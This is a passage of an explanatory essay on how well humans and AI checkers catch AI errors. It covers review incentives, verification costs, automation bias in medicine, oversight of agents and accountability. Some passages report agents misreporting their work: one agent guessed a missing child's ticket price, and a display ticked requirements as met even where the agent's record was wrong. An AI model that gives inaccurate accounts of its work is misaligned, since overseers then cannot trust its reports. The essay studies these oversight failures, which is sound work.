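The employer has to pay this bonus on nearly every task, because nearly every result is correct whether or not anyone checked it. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that with simple bonuses like this one, expected pay must grow at least in proportion to one divided by the AI's error rate, even if the employer checks only a random sample of results and pays the bonus only on those. Even under more complicated schemes, such as a bonus for reaching a target accuracy, pay that depends only on accuracy must rise without limit as the AI approaches perfection.

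Errors this rare can go unchecked if the loss from each is small. But suppose an uncaught error causes a loss equal to a million minutes of work, or about eight years full-time. Even with an error rate of 0.1 percent, a ten-minute check prevents an expected loss of 500 minutes. The employer would have to pay a bonus worth 20,060 minutes of work to get the check done, so it isn't done, even though it is well worth the time. According to a summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, a rational company might then delay adopting the AI, rely on it entirely and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable one that keeps people engaged.

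The proofs assume that pay can't fall below zero. A large fine for each error would give the same incentive and cost the employer little, because errors are rare. Lawyers face a similar penalty. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that they check AI-written briefs because courts punish those who file invented citations, which leaves lawyers worse off if they don't check than if they do. But few employers could fine ordinary staff 20,060 minutes' pay, or about two months' wages, for one mistake. The model also leaves out conscience. Many nurses would check a dose without any bonus, though probably less carefully after a thousand correct doses.

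Yin and colleagues propose that the employer plant errors by making the AI give a wrong answer in a small, random share of tasks, and pay a bonus to workers who correct it. If the invented employer plants errors in 5 percent of tasks, a worker who checks lightly will catch half of them, so the employer now pays the bonus on only 2.5 percent of tasks. A bonus of about 460 minutes' pay is again enough, and it averages about 11.5 minutes' pay per task, even when the AI itself errs only once in a thousand tasks.

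Planted errors also let the employer measure how many errors its reviewers catch. They make errors more common, which may help because people tend to miss rare targets. But realistic errors are hard to create, and workers who learn to recognise the planted ones can collect the bonus without looking for real ones. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing real AI mistakes that people later corrected.

The method needed roughly 80 percent less money than other methods to produce equally precise estimates on data from a US election survey, and roughly 70 percent less on protein data. But the tests used a formula to simulate workers' effort instead of paying people to check anything, so they don't show whether real reviewers would respond as the theory predicts.

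### Cheap checks and expensive ones

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, treat the cost of checking as the main limit on how much AI can safely do. In their model, a task is safe to automate if the AI is cheaper than a person and checking the result costs less than someone is willing to spend on it. The cost of a check depends on the expert's wage, the expert's experience and how long it takes to find out whether the result was right, which can range from milliseconds for a programming error to years for a bad investment.

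Computer-checked proofs are among the easiest results to verify. A mathematician or an AI writes the proof in a formal language, and a program called a proof checker confirms that every step follows from the rules of logic. The AI may have produced a thousand failed attempts first, but the checker rejects those with almost no human attention. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what it should, which is usually much less work than following the proof. Software tests also run automatically but give weaker assurance, since a program can pass all its tests and fail on a case that nobody thought to include.

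Medical images are at the other extreme. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with equations. One can check a proposed solution to an equation by substituting it back in, but someone checking a proposed reading of a scan may have to look for the same abnormality again. At the imaginary hospital, a radiologist who checks a scan that the AI has cleared has to do as much work as if she were reading it without the AI.

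Factual writing can cost much more to check than to produce. In *VEX-Bench* (2026), AI models wrote misinformation and AI agents fact-checked it. The cheapest models wrote an article for about 0.1 cents, and checking it cost more than 20 cents, mostly for web searches. Twenty cents is very little for one article, but the ratio matters to anyone who has to check everything strangers publish.

Many tasks involve both quick and slow checks. A lawyer can quickly find out whether a case cited by an AI exists, but has to read it to know whether it supports the argument. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) sets out a lawyer's options when a check is slow. The lawyer can split up the task and use the AI only for the parts that it does reliably and that are easy to verify. The lawyer can also decline the task, do it without the AI, check everything even if that means redoing the work, or check what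 is feasible and accept responsibility for the rest. Relying on the AI without any review is not allowed.

Catalini and colleagues predict that the cost of automating tasks will keep falling faster than the cost of checking them. Companies would then deploy more and more AI whose work is too expensive to verify, especially if other people bear the losses. This argument is theoretical, with no data to test it, and it may underestimate how much cheaper checking can become. Translating a proof into a formal language lets a computer check it with little human effort, and AI is making that translation easier. A similar shortcut is harder to imagine for judging a company's strategy or a prisoner's chance of reoffending, because people must wait to see the outcome.

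### Checking part of the output

A reviewer doesn't have to check everything with equal care. At the hospital, 390 of the 480 scans that the AI flags are false alarms, so a perfect second look at a flagged scan prevents 0.81 false alarms on average. Only 10 of the 9,520 cleared scans are misses. If one miss is as bad as 50 false alarms, a perfect second look at a cleared scan prevents harm equal to about 0.05 false alarms on average, so checking a flagged scan is about 15 times as valuable. Rereading all the cleared scans would prevent more total harm than rereading all the flagged ones, equal to 500 false alarms compared with 390, but would take about 20 times as many readings.

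When an AI reports its confidence, reviewers can make finer distinctions about what to check. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, measured how much review this saves on six kinds of document work in financial services, from extracting fund terms to comparing filings. Four AI models did each kind of work in three ways. The plain version did only the task. The second also had to cite the source passage for each item, state its confidence and decline when the document didn't support an answer. The third then reread and corrected its own output. Each combination ran three times, producing 5,093 scored items.

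Ahuja assumed that a reviewer would start with the items the AI was least confident about and stop when no more than 1 percent of all items were still wrong. Ahuja chose the stopping point using half of the cases and tested it on the other half, to avoid using hindsight.

| | Plain | Citations and confidence | With self-checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items correct | 96.2% | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| Share needing review | 100% | 49% | 44% |
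| Combinations that met the 1% limit | 20 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Average running time | 9.7 seconds | 11.9 seconds | 22.1 seconds |

Citations and stated confidence halved the share needing review but did not make the AI more accurate. The reduction comes from the confidence ratings, which reviewers can use to decide where to look. Citations might also make each check faster, but the study did not time any checks or use human reviewers. The confidence ratings were only weakly informative, scoring 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, which helps explain why too many errors got through in three combinations. Self-checking more than doubled the running time of the plain version and reduced the share needing review by only another five percentage points.

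The 100 percent figure for the plain version is partly a matter of definition, because without confidence ratings Ahuja's method gives the reviewer no way to choose which items to check. A real firm could choose by type of work, since every model extracted fixed fields without error, while only about 80 percent of items were right when the models had to reconcile a closing balance with a list of transactions. Four of the six kinds of work also used synthetic documents, which are tidier than real ones. This is a small study by one independent researcher, so "about half" is a better reading than 49 percent. Its main lesson is still sound, which is that buyers should ask a vendor how well its AI's confidence predicts its errors, as well as how often it is right.

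### More work than reviewers can read

Software companies now have to decide, on a large scale, what to check. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief called in June 2025 for twice as many merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged. By April 2026 each active developer was producing about twice as many pull requests as in early 2025, and the company labelled around 90 percent of them as AI-written.

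The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Human reviewers looked at 89 percent of pull requests before the change and 68 percent at the end. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 percent, while AI review rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

He and colleagues found no sign that more bad code got through. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Much of the earlier human review may not have been worth the effort, or the damage may be of a kind these measures miss, such as security holes or code that nobody understands well enough to maintain. The study was not randomized and covers one company with unlimited AI budgets. Bad software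 changes are also often easy to reverse, so the result is weak evidence about settings where errors are permanent.

Open-source AI projects show a similar pattern. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), people other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower. Weighting the results by contributor removes this gap, so it may have more to do with which contributors use AI than with how people treat AI code. Among contributors the study calls "fleet operators", the rate fell from about 50 percent in early 2024 to below 30 percent.

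Hiring more reviewers may only delay overload. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) defines the load on reviewers as the number of items multiplied by the time each one needs. If the load grows by 30 percent a year and capacity otherwise stays the same, doubling the number of reviewers delays overload by 2.6 years. Even a permanent 95 percent cut in the load delays it by only 11.4 years. Naito therefore proposes limiting how much material enters review, for example by making people who submit a lot wait longer.

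This argument is meant for places where anyone can submit work, such as patent offices, courts and scientific journals. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the surge to AI. A hospital with a fixed number of patients doesn't face the same growth. A workload can't grow by 30 percent a year forever, but it could easily do so for long enough to overwhelm an institution.

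### AI that checks AI

The quickest way to get more checking is to have another AI do it. In the invented task, if an AI checker takes 1 minute and catches 60 percent of errors, and each missed error loses 2,000 minutes, the total is 43.8 minutes, compared with 53.85 for the deep human check. If the checker catches only 29 percent, the total rises to 73.87 minutes, and either human check would be better. Neither total includes the time people spend dismissing the checker's false alarms.

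Small models have done about as badly as the second checker. Jin and colleagues tested six of them on questions about medical images, asking each model to judge its own answers in a fresh session. On average, the models accepted 71 percent of the wrong answers. All six accepted their own errors more often than those of other models, even though they weren't told whose answers they were judging. Having a model answer the question again without seeing its first answer helped little, because 79 percent of the time it repeated the error or gave a compatible one.

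Asking a narrower question worked better. The researchers had the model work out what visible detail would distinguish its answer from an alternative, then look for that detail without seeing either answer. The share of wrong answers accepted was 14.6 percentage points lower than with the best method that hid the original answer. The models tested are far smaller than the strongest ones of late 2026, which may check images much better.

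Using a different model as the checker seems to help, though the evidence is thin. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Two reviews by Opus 4.6 found 42.7 percent of the errors, while one review by Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7 percent. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. A cheaper model from a third company was no better than Opus 4.6. Song also reports that the same-model reviews can't be fully verified because their records lack the raw output.

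A second AI adds less as a checker if it fails on the same cases as the first. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* warns that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence, because similar systems have similar blind spots. A 2025 study of over 350 language models by Kim and colleagues, cited by Song, found that when two models were both wrong on one set of tests, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a quite different kind of AI judge.

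*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared three leading models as checkers and found that their errors overlapped by only 16 percent on research tasks and 21 percent on coding tasks. Some overlap would occur by chance, and how much depends on how often the checkers err. If two checkers each failed on a random 15 percent of cases, both would be wrong on about 8 percent of the cases that either got wrong. An overlap of 16 percent would then be about twice what chance predicts, but it would still leave plenty of errors for a second checker to find.

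Shared errors matter most when the loss is large enough to need a human check as well. At a loss of 20,000 minutes, the deep human check alone brings the total to 98.85 minutes. Running the 60 percent AI checker first lowers the total to 69.94, provided the person still catches 95 percent of the errors that the AI checker leaves. But if the AI checker also misses every error that the person would miss, the total is 99.85. The AI check then adds a minute without catching anything the person would have missed, and it could do harm if the person checks less carefully because of it.

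## Whether people catch AI errors when they are told to oversee it

The last check on a high-stakes AI is usually a person. *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires providers to build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand what the system can and can't do, monitor it and notice when something goes wrong. Overseers must also be able to reject an output or stop the system. The article names automation bias and requires providers to help overseers stay aware of it.

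Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect for many systems in August 2026, but an amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed it. According to a law firm's summary, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), it will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

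Doctors in the United States already face a similar expectation. The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) represents the boards that license and discipline them. Its guidance to those boards, *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024), states that "the physician is ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and should answer for any harm.

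Both documents assume that a person can catch the errors. Testing whether people do requires a definition of success, and Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) suggest two in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. Oversight might count as successful if the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone, or if they do no worse than the person alone. The harder test is the comparison with whichever of the two performs better alone.

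At the imaginary hospital, one miss is as bad as 50 false alarms. By that measure, the AI's errors are as bad as 890 false alarms and the human reader's are as bad as 1,200. A radiologist who oversees the AI improves on it only if the errors they make together are equivalent to fewer than 890 false alarms. If they are equivalent to 1,000, patients are still better off than before the hospital bought the AI, but they would be even better off if the radiologist left its decisions alone.

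### An AI that got steadily worse

Schlicker and colleagues applied both definitions to an AI whose accuracy fell without warning. They describe their 48 participants as physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. The rest were 19 residents and 11 experienced doctors. Each participant classified 40 heart sound recordings as normal or abnormal, with an AI recommendation for each.

The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96 percent accurate when its developers validated it. But they had edited its recommendations so that 90 percent were right in the first block of ten recordings, 60 percent in the second, 50 percent in the third and none in the last. In the last block, they also paired each sound with an image made from a different recording, as a further sign that something had gone badly wrong.

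Participants' accuracy fell from 81 percent in the first block to 58 percent in the last. Half of the recordings were normal, so guessing would have given about 50 percent. Half of the participants gave their own verdict before they saw the AI's, and the accuracy of those unaided verdicts stayed about the same throughout, so the recordings hadn't become harder.

In the first block, participants overseeing the AI did worse than the AI itself, which was right 90 percent of the time. In the other three blocks, they did better than the AI but worse than people working without it. They caught some of the AI's errors but adopted too many of the others.

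When the researchers asked participants afterwards what they had noticed, only six of the 48 mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. Eighteen mentioned it when asked directly whether the system had changed. Participants' confidence in their own diagnoses had dropped sooner than their trust in the AI. The researchers tentatively suggest that the advertised 96 percent accuracy led people to doubt themselves when they disagreed with the AI.

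As far as the published procedure shows, participants did not learn whether an answer was right, as is often the case in real work. This made the task hard, because they could detect a failing AI only by noticing that they disagreed with it more often. A doctor who isn't sure what she heard could easily attribute the extra disagreement to her own poor performance that day.

The experiment has several limits, most of which Schlicker and colleagues point out. Participants couldn't examine a patient or see any other test results. The AI's accuracy only ever fell, and fell quickly, whereas a real fault might be subtler or come and go. Every participant had the blocks in the same order, which may have affected the results. The last block combined wrong recommendations with mismatched images, so their effects can't be separated. The study found no effect of experience, but with only 11 experienced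 doctors it could have missed one. The laboratory also left out fatigue and time pressure, which would probably make oversight harder.

The researchers conclude that hospitals and developers should monitor an AI across many patients instead of relying on the clinicians treating individual patients to do it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a case that supports this. Hundreds of US hospitals used a model from the company Epic to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. A later study of 38,455 hospital stays found that the model had missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 percent of its alerts were false alarms. Clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, so they could not have learned these error rates from any single alert.

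### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A popular remedy is to make people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's, which psychologists call a form of cognitive forcing. Weighing the evidence first is meant to lead people to treat the AI's answer as a second opinion instead of a starting point. The remedy had some support before 2026, notably from an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), *To Trust or to Think*, in which this kind of forcing reduced overreliance on AI.

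In the heart-sound study, the 24 people who judged first did about as well across the four blocks as the 24 who saw the AI's answer first. In the last block, where the AI was always wrong, those who judged first got 52 percent of answers right, compared with 65 percent for the other group. Many who judged first had reached the correct answer and then changed it.

That last result surprised the researchers and rests on ten recordings and two small groups, so it isn't a good enough reason to abandon judging first. Judging first also gives a hospital a record of how its doctors perform without the AI, which it needs to know whether the AI is making them worse. The practice takes extra time, but Schlicker and colleagues suggest it could help doctors keep their skills.

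There is some evidence that skills do fade. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, who look for growths in the bowel that could turn into cancer. In the three months before their clinics introduced an AI that points out these growths, they found at least one in 28.4 percent of examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of the examinations they did without the AI. The patients may have changed over those six months, so this is only an early warning. But if the decline is real, unaided doctors get worse every year, and a combined system that only matches them can get worse too.

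### Following a wrong answer

Automation bias, or following a machine against the evidence, can lead someone to act on a wrong recommendation or overlook a problem because the machine didn't raise an alarm.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), which Sánchez reviews, is the classic demonstration of people acting on wrong recommendations in medical imaging. Twenty-seven radiologists used a standard scale to rate how suspicious each of 50 mammograms looked, after seeing a rating that supposedly came from a new AI. The first ten of these supposed AI ratings were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

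| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly, suggestion right | Rated correctly, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The experiment used no real AI and measured how people respond to advice, so better models haven't made it obsolete. But the size of the effect may be different in clinical practice, because the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the answers. It also isn't clear that wrong advice affects doctors more when it comes from a machine. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert.

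A missing AI prompt can mislead people too. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service each read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median sensitivity was 71 percent without the prompts and 39 percent with them. This matters for the imaginary hospital, where the AI misses 10 diseased scans in every batch and the radiologist is supposed to find them. But the study was small, and the researchers deliberately included more AI errors than would occur in real screening.

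A larger experiment shows that the influence of AI advice is harmful only when the advice is bad. *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (Ohio State University, 2025) reports on 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses who rated their worry about each of ten patients from 0 to 10. Depending on the condition, they saw the patient's data alone, with an AI's prediction of an emergency, with AI notes pointing out relevant details, or with both.

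Accurate predictions improved participants' performance by 50 to 60 percent, while the most inaccurate ones reduced it by more than 100 percent. The university doesn't explain the scale, but a fall that large presumably means participants became more worried about stable patients than about deteriorating ones. The notes made little difference, even when they pointed to data that contradicted the prediction. The researchers say the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, overwhelmed everything else on the screen.

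Training people in AI may not be enough to prevent automation bias. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) reports a 2026 trial in which 44 doctors, all with 20 hours of training in AI, worked through six written cases and could consult a language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted serious errors in the model's advice on three cases. These doctors scored 76 percent, compared with 90 percent for the others.

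As Sánchez points out, the trial can't show whether the training helped, because it had no untrained doctors for comparison. Untrained doctors might have done even worse, so the result doesn't support the view of Ashoo, who is also a physician, that the training made no difference. The trial does show that doctors still had a lot of automation bias after 20 hours of training, so merely being aware of the problem, as Article 14 requires, is unlikely to be enough. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the Act puts the duty on providers and does too little about the design of systems and the conditions in which people use them, which also cause the bias.

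### Errors that look right

How many errors a reviewer catches depends heavily on what the errors look like. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial in a children's emergency department. Researchers randomly assigned 153 children to have their discharge documents either written from templates, as usual, or drafted by a language model for a doctor to correct. They could analyse 117 cases, 58 of them with AI drafts.

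Doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts. They removed 18 of the 22 statements the model had added without support in the child's records, but corrected only 6 of the 22 abbreviations it had spelled out wrongly. An invented symptom stands out to a doctor who has just seen the child, but a wrong expansion is harder to spot because it is a real medical term where one is expected. "RTA", for example, can mean a road traffic accident or a kidney disorder.

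The reviewers in this trial may have done well enough. None of the 117 final records contained a discrepancy that assessors rated as seriously consequential, and families understood the documents equally well in both groups. But the trial covered only one department and fewer than 60 AI drafts, too few to rule out serious errors that occur once in a few hundred drafts. Yesil rightly advises hospitals to compare the drafts with the final records to see which errors got through, because the number of edits doesn't show that.

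Omissions are even harder to notice, because there is nothing on the page to question. In *CARE* (2026), three clinicians compared AI summaries with the original medical texts and found 50 percent of the important omissions. With software that flagged possible omissions, the figure rose to 79 percent and the review took no longer. However, the 79 percent includes every omission the software flagged, whether or not the clinician acted on it.

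In a September 2026 study that Ashoo summarises, junior clinicians detected 15.8 percent of the false statements in medical information written by GPT-4o, the lowest catch rate in these studies. Thirteen percent of the clinicians found none. The encounters were simulated, and senior doctors might do better. These studies don't support any single figure for the share of errors a human reviewer catches. If a hospital assumes its doctors find half of the errors, that estimate could be badly wrong for some kinds of error even if it is right for others.

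### Checking what an agent has done

A person overseeing an AI agent has much more to read. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and shows a running record of its steps with screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had used agents before.

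In the first study, people supervised the agent on three everyday tasks at once. Adding a pizza to an online shopping cart went wrong in one of nine completed attempts, and finding every tuna appetiser on a recipe site went wrong in five of ten. Working out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium went wrong in ten of twelve, most often (six times) because the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed this, but none arrived at the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website but decided, "I'm just gonna trust it."

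The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. People recognised a wrong answer 39 percent of the time with a flowchart of the steps, 52 percent with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65 percent with a list of the requirements for the answer and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between designs, so the percentages are only a rough guide, and the participants' comments are more informative. Participants said they often accepted wrong answers because the steps looked reasonable. A flowchart shows the steps but not whether the agent carried them out properly.

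For the third study, the researchers built the list of requirements and assumptions into a new display, linked it to the full record and compared it with the original. Each participant judged four answers with each display, half of them wrong. The published percentages and averages imply these counts:

| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
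| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when rejecting a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display saved time, but it didn't help people find more errors, and they were more confident about the ones they missed. The researchers suspect this was because of the green ticks, which appeared beside each requirement the agent had recorded as met, even if the record was wrong. With only 12 participants, the differences could partly be due to chance. Still, judging the displays by how confident users felt would have favored the new one, even though it didn't help them catch more errors.

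### Rejecting a right answer

People also make the opposite mistake and override a machine that is right. Oversight that prevents many errors can still do harm on balance if it introduces enough new ones. For yes-or-no decisions, the result is:

accuracy with oversight = *a* × (1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*) × *c*

Oversight improves on the AI only if (1 − *a*) × *c* is greater than *a* × *w*, where *a* is the AI's accuracy, *c* is the share of its errors that the person corrects, and *w* is the share of its correct answers that the person wrongly overrides. If the AI is right 90 percent of the time and the person corrects half of its errors, oversight helps only if the person overrides less than about 5.6 percent of its correct answers. If the AI is right 99 percent of the time, the limit falls to about 0.5 percent.

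The participants in the heart-sound study went well over the limit in the first block. The AI was right on nine recordings out of ten and they averaged 81 percent, so they must have rejected at least a tenth of its correct answers. If they also corrected all of its errors, they must have rejected about a fifth. These same people later followed the AI too often when it was broken.

Accuracy counts all errors equally, so it can improve even as harm increases. Suppose a radiologist at the imaginary hospital reviews the 480 scans that the AI flags and dismisses 300 of the 390 false alarms, but also dismisses 9 of the 90 scans that do show disease. The combined system now has 19 misses and 90 false alarms, so total errors have fallen from 400 to 109. But if one miss is as bad as 50 false alarms, the harm has risen from 890 to 19 × 50 + 90 = 1,040, because the nine wrong dismissals add 450 and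 the 300 correct ones remove only 300.

Doctors who use language models show signs of the same problem. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases. The median score was 76 percent for doctors with access to GPT-4 and 74 percent for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The researchers suggested that some doctors dismissed correct advice that contradicted their first impression. Others may have asked poor questions, but the trial didn't measure either.

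Editing can also remove useful information. JUCM, a journal of urgent care medicine, summarises a South Korean study in which six emergency doctors wrote discharge notes with and without AI drafts. On a five-point scale for completeness, notes written without AI scored 4.03, edited AI drafts 4.23 and unedited drafts 4.34. Editing made the drafts slightly less complete, though they were still more complete than the notes written without AI. The doctors may have cut some details on purpose, since more detail doesn't always make a note better.

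### Do higher stakes call for more human control?

Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, argues in an article for the US Military Academy's Modern War Institute that last-minute human approval is least reliable where people most want it. He reasons that when little is at stake, errors are usually visible and there is time to reverse them, so a person can act as a backstop. In combat there is little time or reliable information, and a strike can't be undone. His view conflicts with the common belief that the more serious a decision is, the more it needs a human's approval. The AI Act, for example, reserves its oversight duty for high-risk systems, and FSMB wants doctors to face closer scrutiny as the AI they use gets nearer to practising medicine itself.

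Santoro's main example is an operator who spots a white van after intelligence has linked a threat to one, and who can't be sure it is the right van. Santoro disputes the usual view that only a human can judge the context, such as whether the van is moving in a way that is odd for the area. He argues that if such cues are regular enough to guide a person, engineers can build them into a model, and if they aren't, the operator is relying on intuition under stress. He answers the objection that every battle is too new for a model trained on past ones by arguing that one hurried person is unlikely to cope with novelty any better.

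Someone has to decide how many missed threats are as bad as one strike on civilians, and Santoro thinks commanders should decide this in advance instead of leaving each operator to improvise. People would set the system's limits during design, then watch it in use for signs that it was failing as a whole. Santoro says this is compatible with US policy, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not require a person to approve every strike.

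Some of the medical evidence supports Santoro. The junior clinicians who caught 15.8 percent of GPT-4o's false statements did no better when the stakes for the patient were higher, so caring more about the outcome doesn't seem to make people able to see an error.

However, the argument assumes that the operator knows no more than the system, which is often untrue. An operator with a recent photograph, or a radio link to someone nearby, may know that a building is now a school when the system's records are out of date. An unsure operator can also wait. Designers could program a system to wait, but they would have to foresee which kinds of doubt should make it do so. And if operators can cancel strikes but not order them, their mistakes can let threats escape but can't cause additional wrongful strikes. Whether that is a good trade depends on the relative weight given to these two errors, which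 Santoro wants commanders to set.

Santoro's alternative also has a weakness, because it needs people to notice that a system is failing. Most participants in the heart-sound study didn't notice, even when every recommendation was wrong. Santoro expects human monitors to have technical help, and statistics from thousands of strikes would reveal more than ten recordings could. But those statistics require finding out which targets were wrong, which can take months in a war.

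The disagreement is more about time and information than about stakes. A rushed approval by someone with the same information as the machine is a poor safeguard, and Santoro is right that it shouldn't be the main one. In medicine, many equally serious decisions can wait a day for another test. In those cases, the higher stakes are a good reason to use a slower and more independent check.

### When someone has to answer for the error

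There is a case for making a person answer for decisions even if that person never improves them. Someone harmed by a wrong diagnosis may want an explanation, compensation or an assurance that the person at fault will not repeat the mistake, and software can't provide these.

FSMB's position partly reflects the fact that medical boards have the power to regulate doctors but not software. The World Medical Association likewise wants the physician to remain the final decision-maker. But making people responsible for errors doesn't make them able to catch them. If the AI in the heart-sound study had been in real use, the doctors would have been responsible for a malfunction that most of them didn't know about. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

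Having a human overseer can also make a bad system look acceptable, as the legal scholar Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). An agency may find it easier to promise that an official will review each decision than to show that the algorithm works.

The need for someone to answer for an AI's errors doesn't determine who that should be. A tribunal held Air Canada liable for its chatbot's mistake although no employee had approved the reply. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers share the responsibility, since they are better placed than a busy doctor to detect a malfunction. Santoro would extend responsibility to everyone who designs, buys, tests or deploys a military system, using the distinctions military law already makes between honest mistakes, negligence and deliberate wrongdoing. An engineer who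 ignored a known fault would face harsher consequences than one who followed proper procedures. Under these arrangements, identifiable people answer for errors, and nobody has to approve each decision just so that there is someone to blame.

### Malpractice risk and the decision to disagree

The possibility of having to defend themselves in court gives doctors another reason to follow or reject an AI's recommendation. The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) expects doctors to have a rationale for following a recommendation, and says that following one without a rationale may fall short of proper care even if the patient does well. A doctor who departs from the recommendation should write down why and be ready to defend the choice if the patient is harmed. Even when nobody can trace how a model reached its answer, the doctor must offer a reasonable interpretation of it.

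Courts have yet to settle when doctors are liable for how they use AI. Sánchez explains that malpractice law compares a doctor's conduct with customary care, and that using AI isn't customary yet. A doctor who follows a wrong recommendation may be liable for the misdiagnosis, and one who rejects a correct recommendation may be liable for ignoring available information. Sánchez cites a September 2026 article by Sokol reporting that the body that handles negligence claims for the National Health Service in England has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor.

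If the two risks are unequal, they can change what doctors do. Suppose that following a wrong AI and overriding a right one would harm the patient equally. The patient is then best served by a doctor who overrides the AI whenever it is more likely wrong than right. But suppose the doctor expects to lose three times as much in court after a harmful override, because the records would show that a machine had given the right answer and the doctor had rejected it. If *q* is the chance that the AI is wrong, overriding is in the doctor's own interest only when:

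*q* × 1 > (1 − *q*) × 3

This means the doctor has to be more than 75 percent sure that the AI is wrong before overriding it. A doctor who is 60 or 70 percent sure will go along with the AI. In the hospital's records this would look like automation bias, but training wouldn't fix it, because the doctor isn't confused. A bonus for correct decisions might offset the legal risk, though the bonus gets more expensive as the AI improves.

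The effect would also depend on what the AI had recommended. When an AI clears a scan, a radiologist who disagrees can order another test, which rarely leads to a lawsuit. Dismissing a scan that the AI has flagged is much more likely to lead to one. If missing a disease is 50 times as bad as ordering an unnecessary test, the cutoff for dismissing a scan is about a 2 percent chance of disease. If fear of a lawsuit makes a miss seem three times as bad as it is, the cutoff drops to about 0.7 percent, and more healthy patients go on to further tests. Sánchez lists this kind of defensive testing as a plausible but still hypothetical result of AI.

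If doctors instead expect more legal trouble for trusting a machine than for trusting themselves, they will override it too often. Sokol recommends that doctors have reasons for accepting or rejecting an AI's advice beyond the fact that the AI gave it, and that they record those reasons. If courts judged doctors by the quality of those reasons, and treated a harmful override no more severely than following harmful advice, the doctor in the example would need to be only 50 percent sure before disagreeing, which is also the best threshold for the patient.

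## When a person and an AI together do better than either alone

A combined system has complementarity if it is more accurate than both the person alone and the AI alone. The doctors in the heart-sound study never reached this standard. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) defines complementarity as a yes-or-no property of one way of working together, tested on one task and one set of cases. A doctor and an AI can therefore have it with one group of patients but not with another. When there are more than two possible answers, they can also reach one together that neither had proposed.

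How much a person and an AI can gain by working together depends on error overlap, the degree to which they fail on the same cases. If they make all the same errors on yes-or-no questions, they always agree, and consulting both gains nothing. If they never fail on the same case, at least one of them is always right, and the only difficulty is working out which one when they disagree.

### Flagging a scan if either reader does, or only if both do

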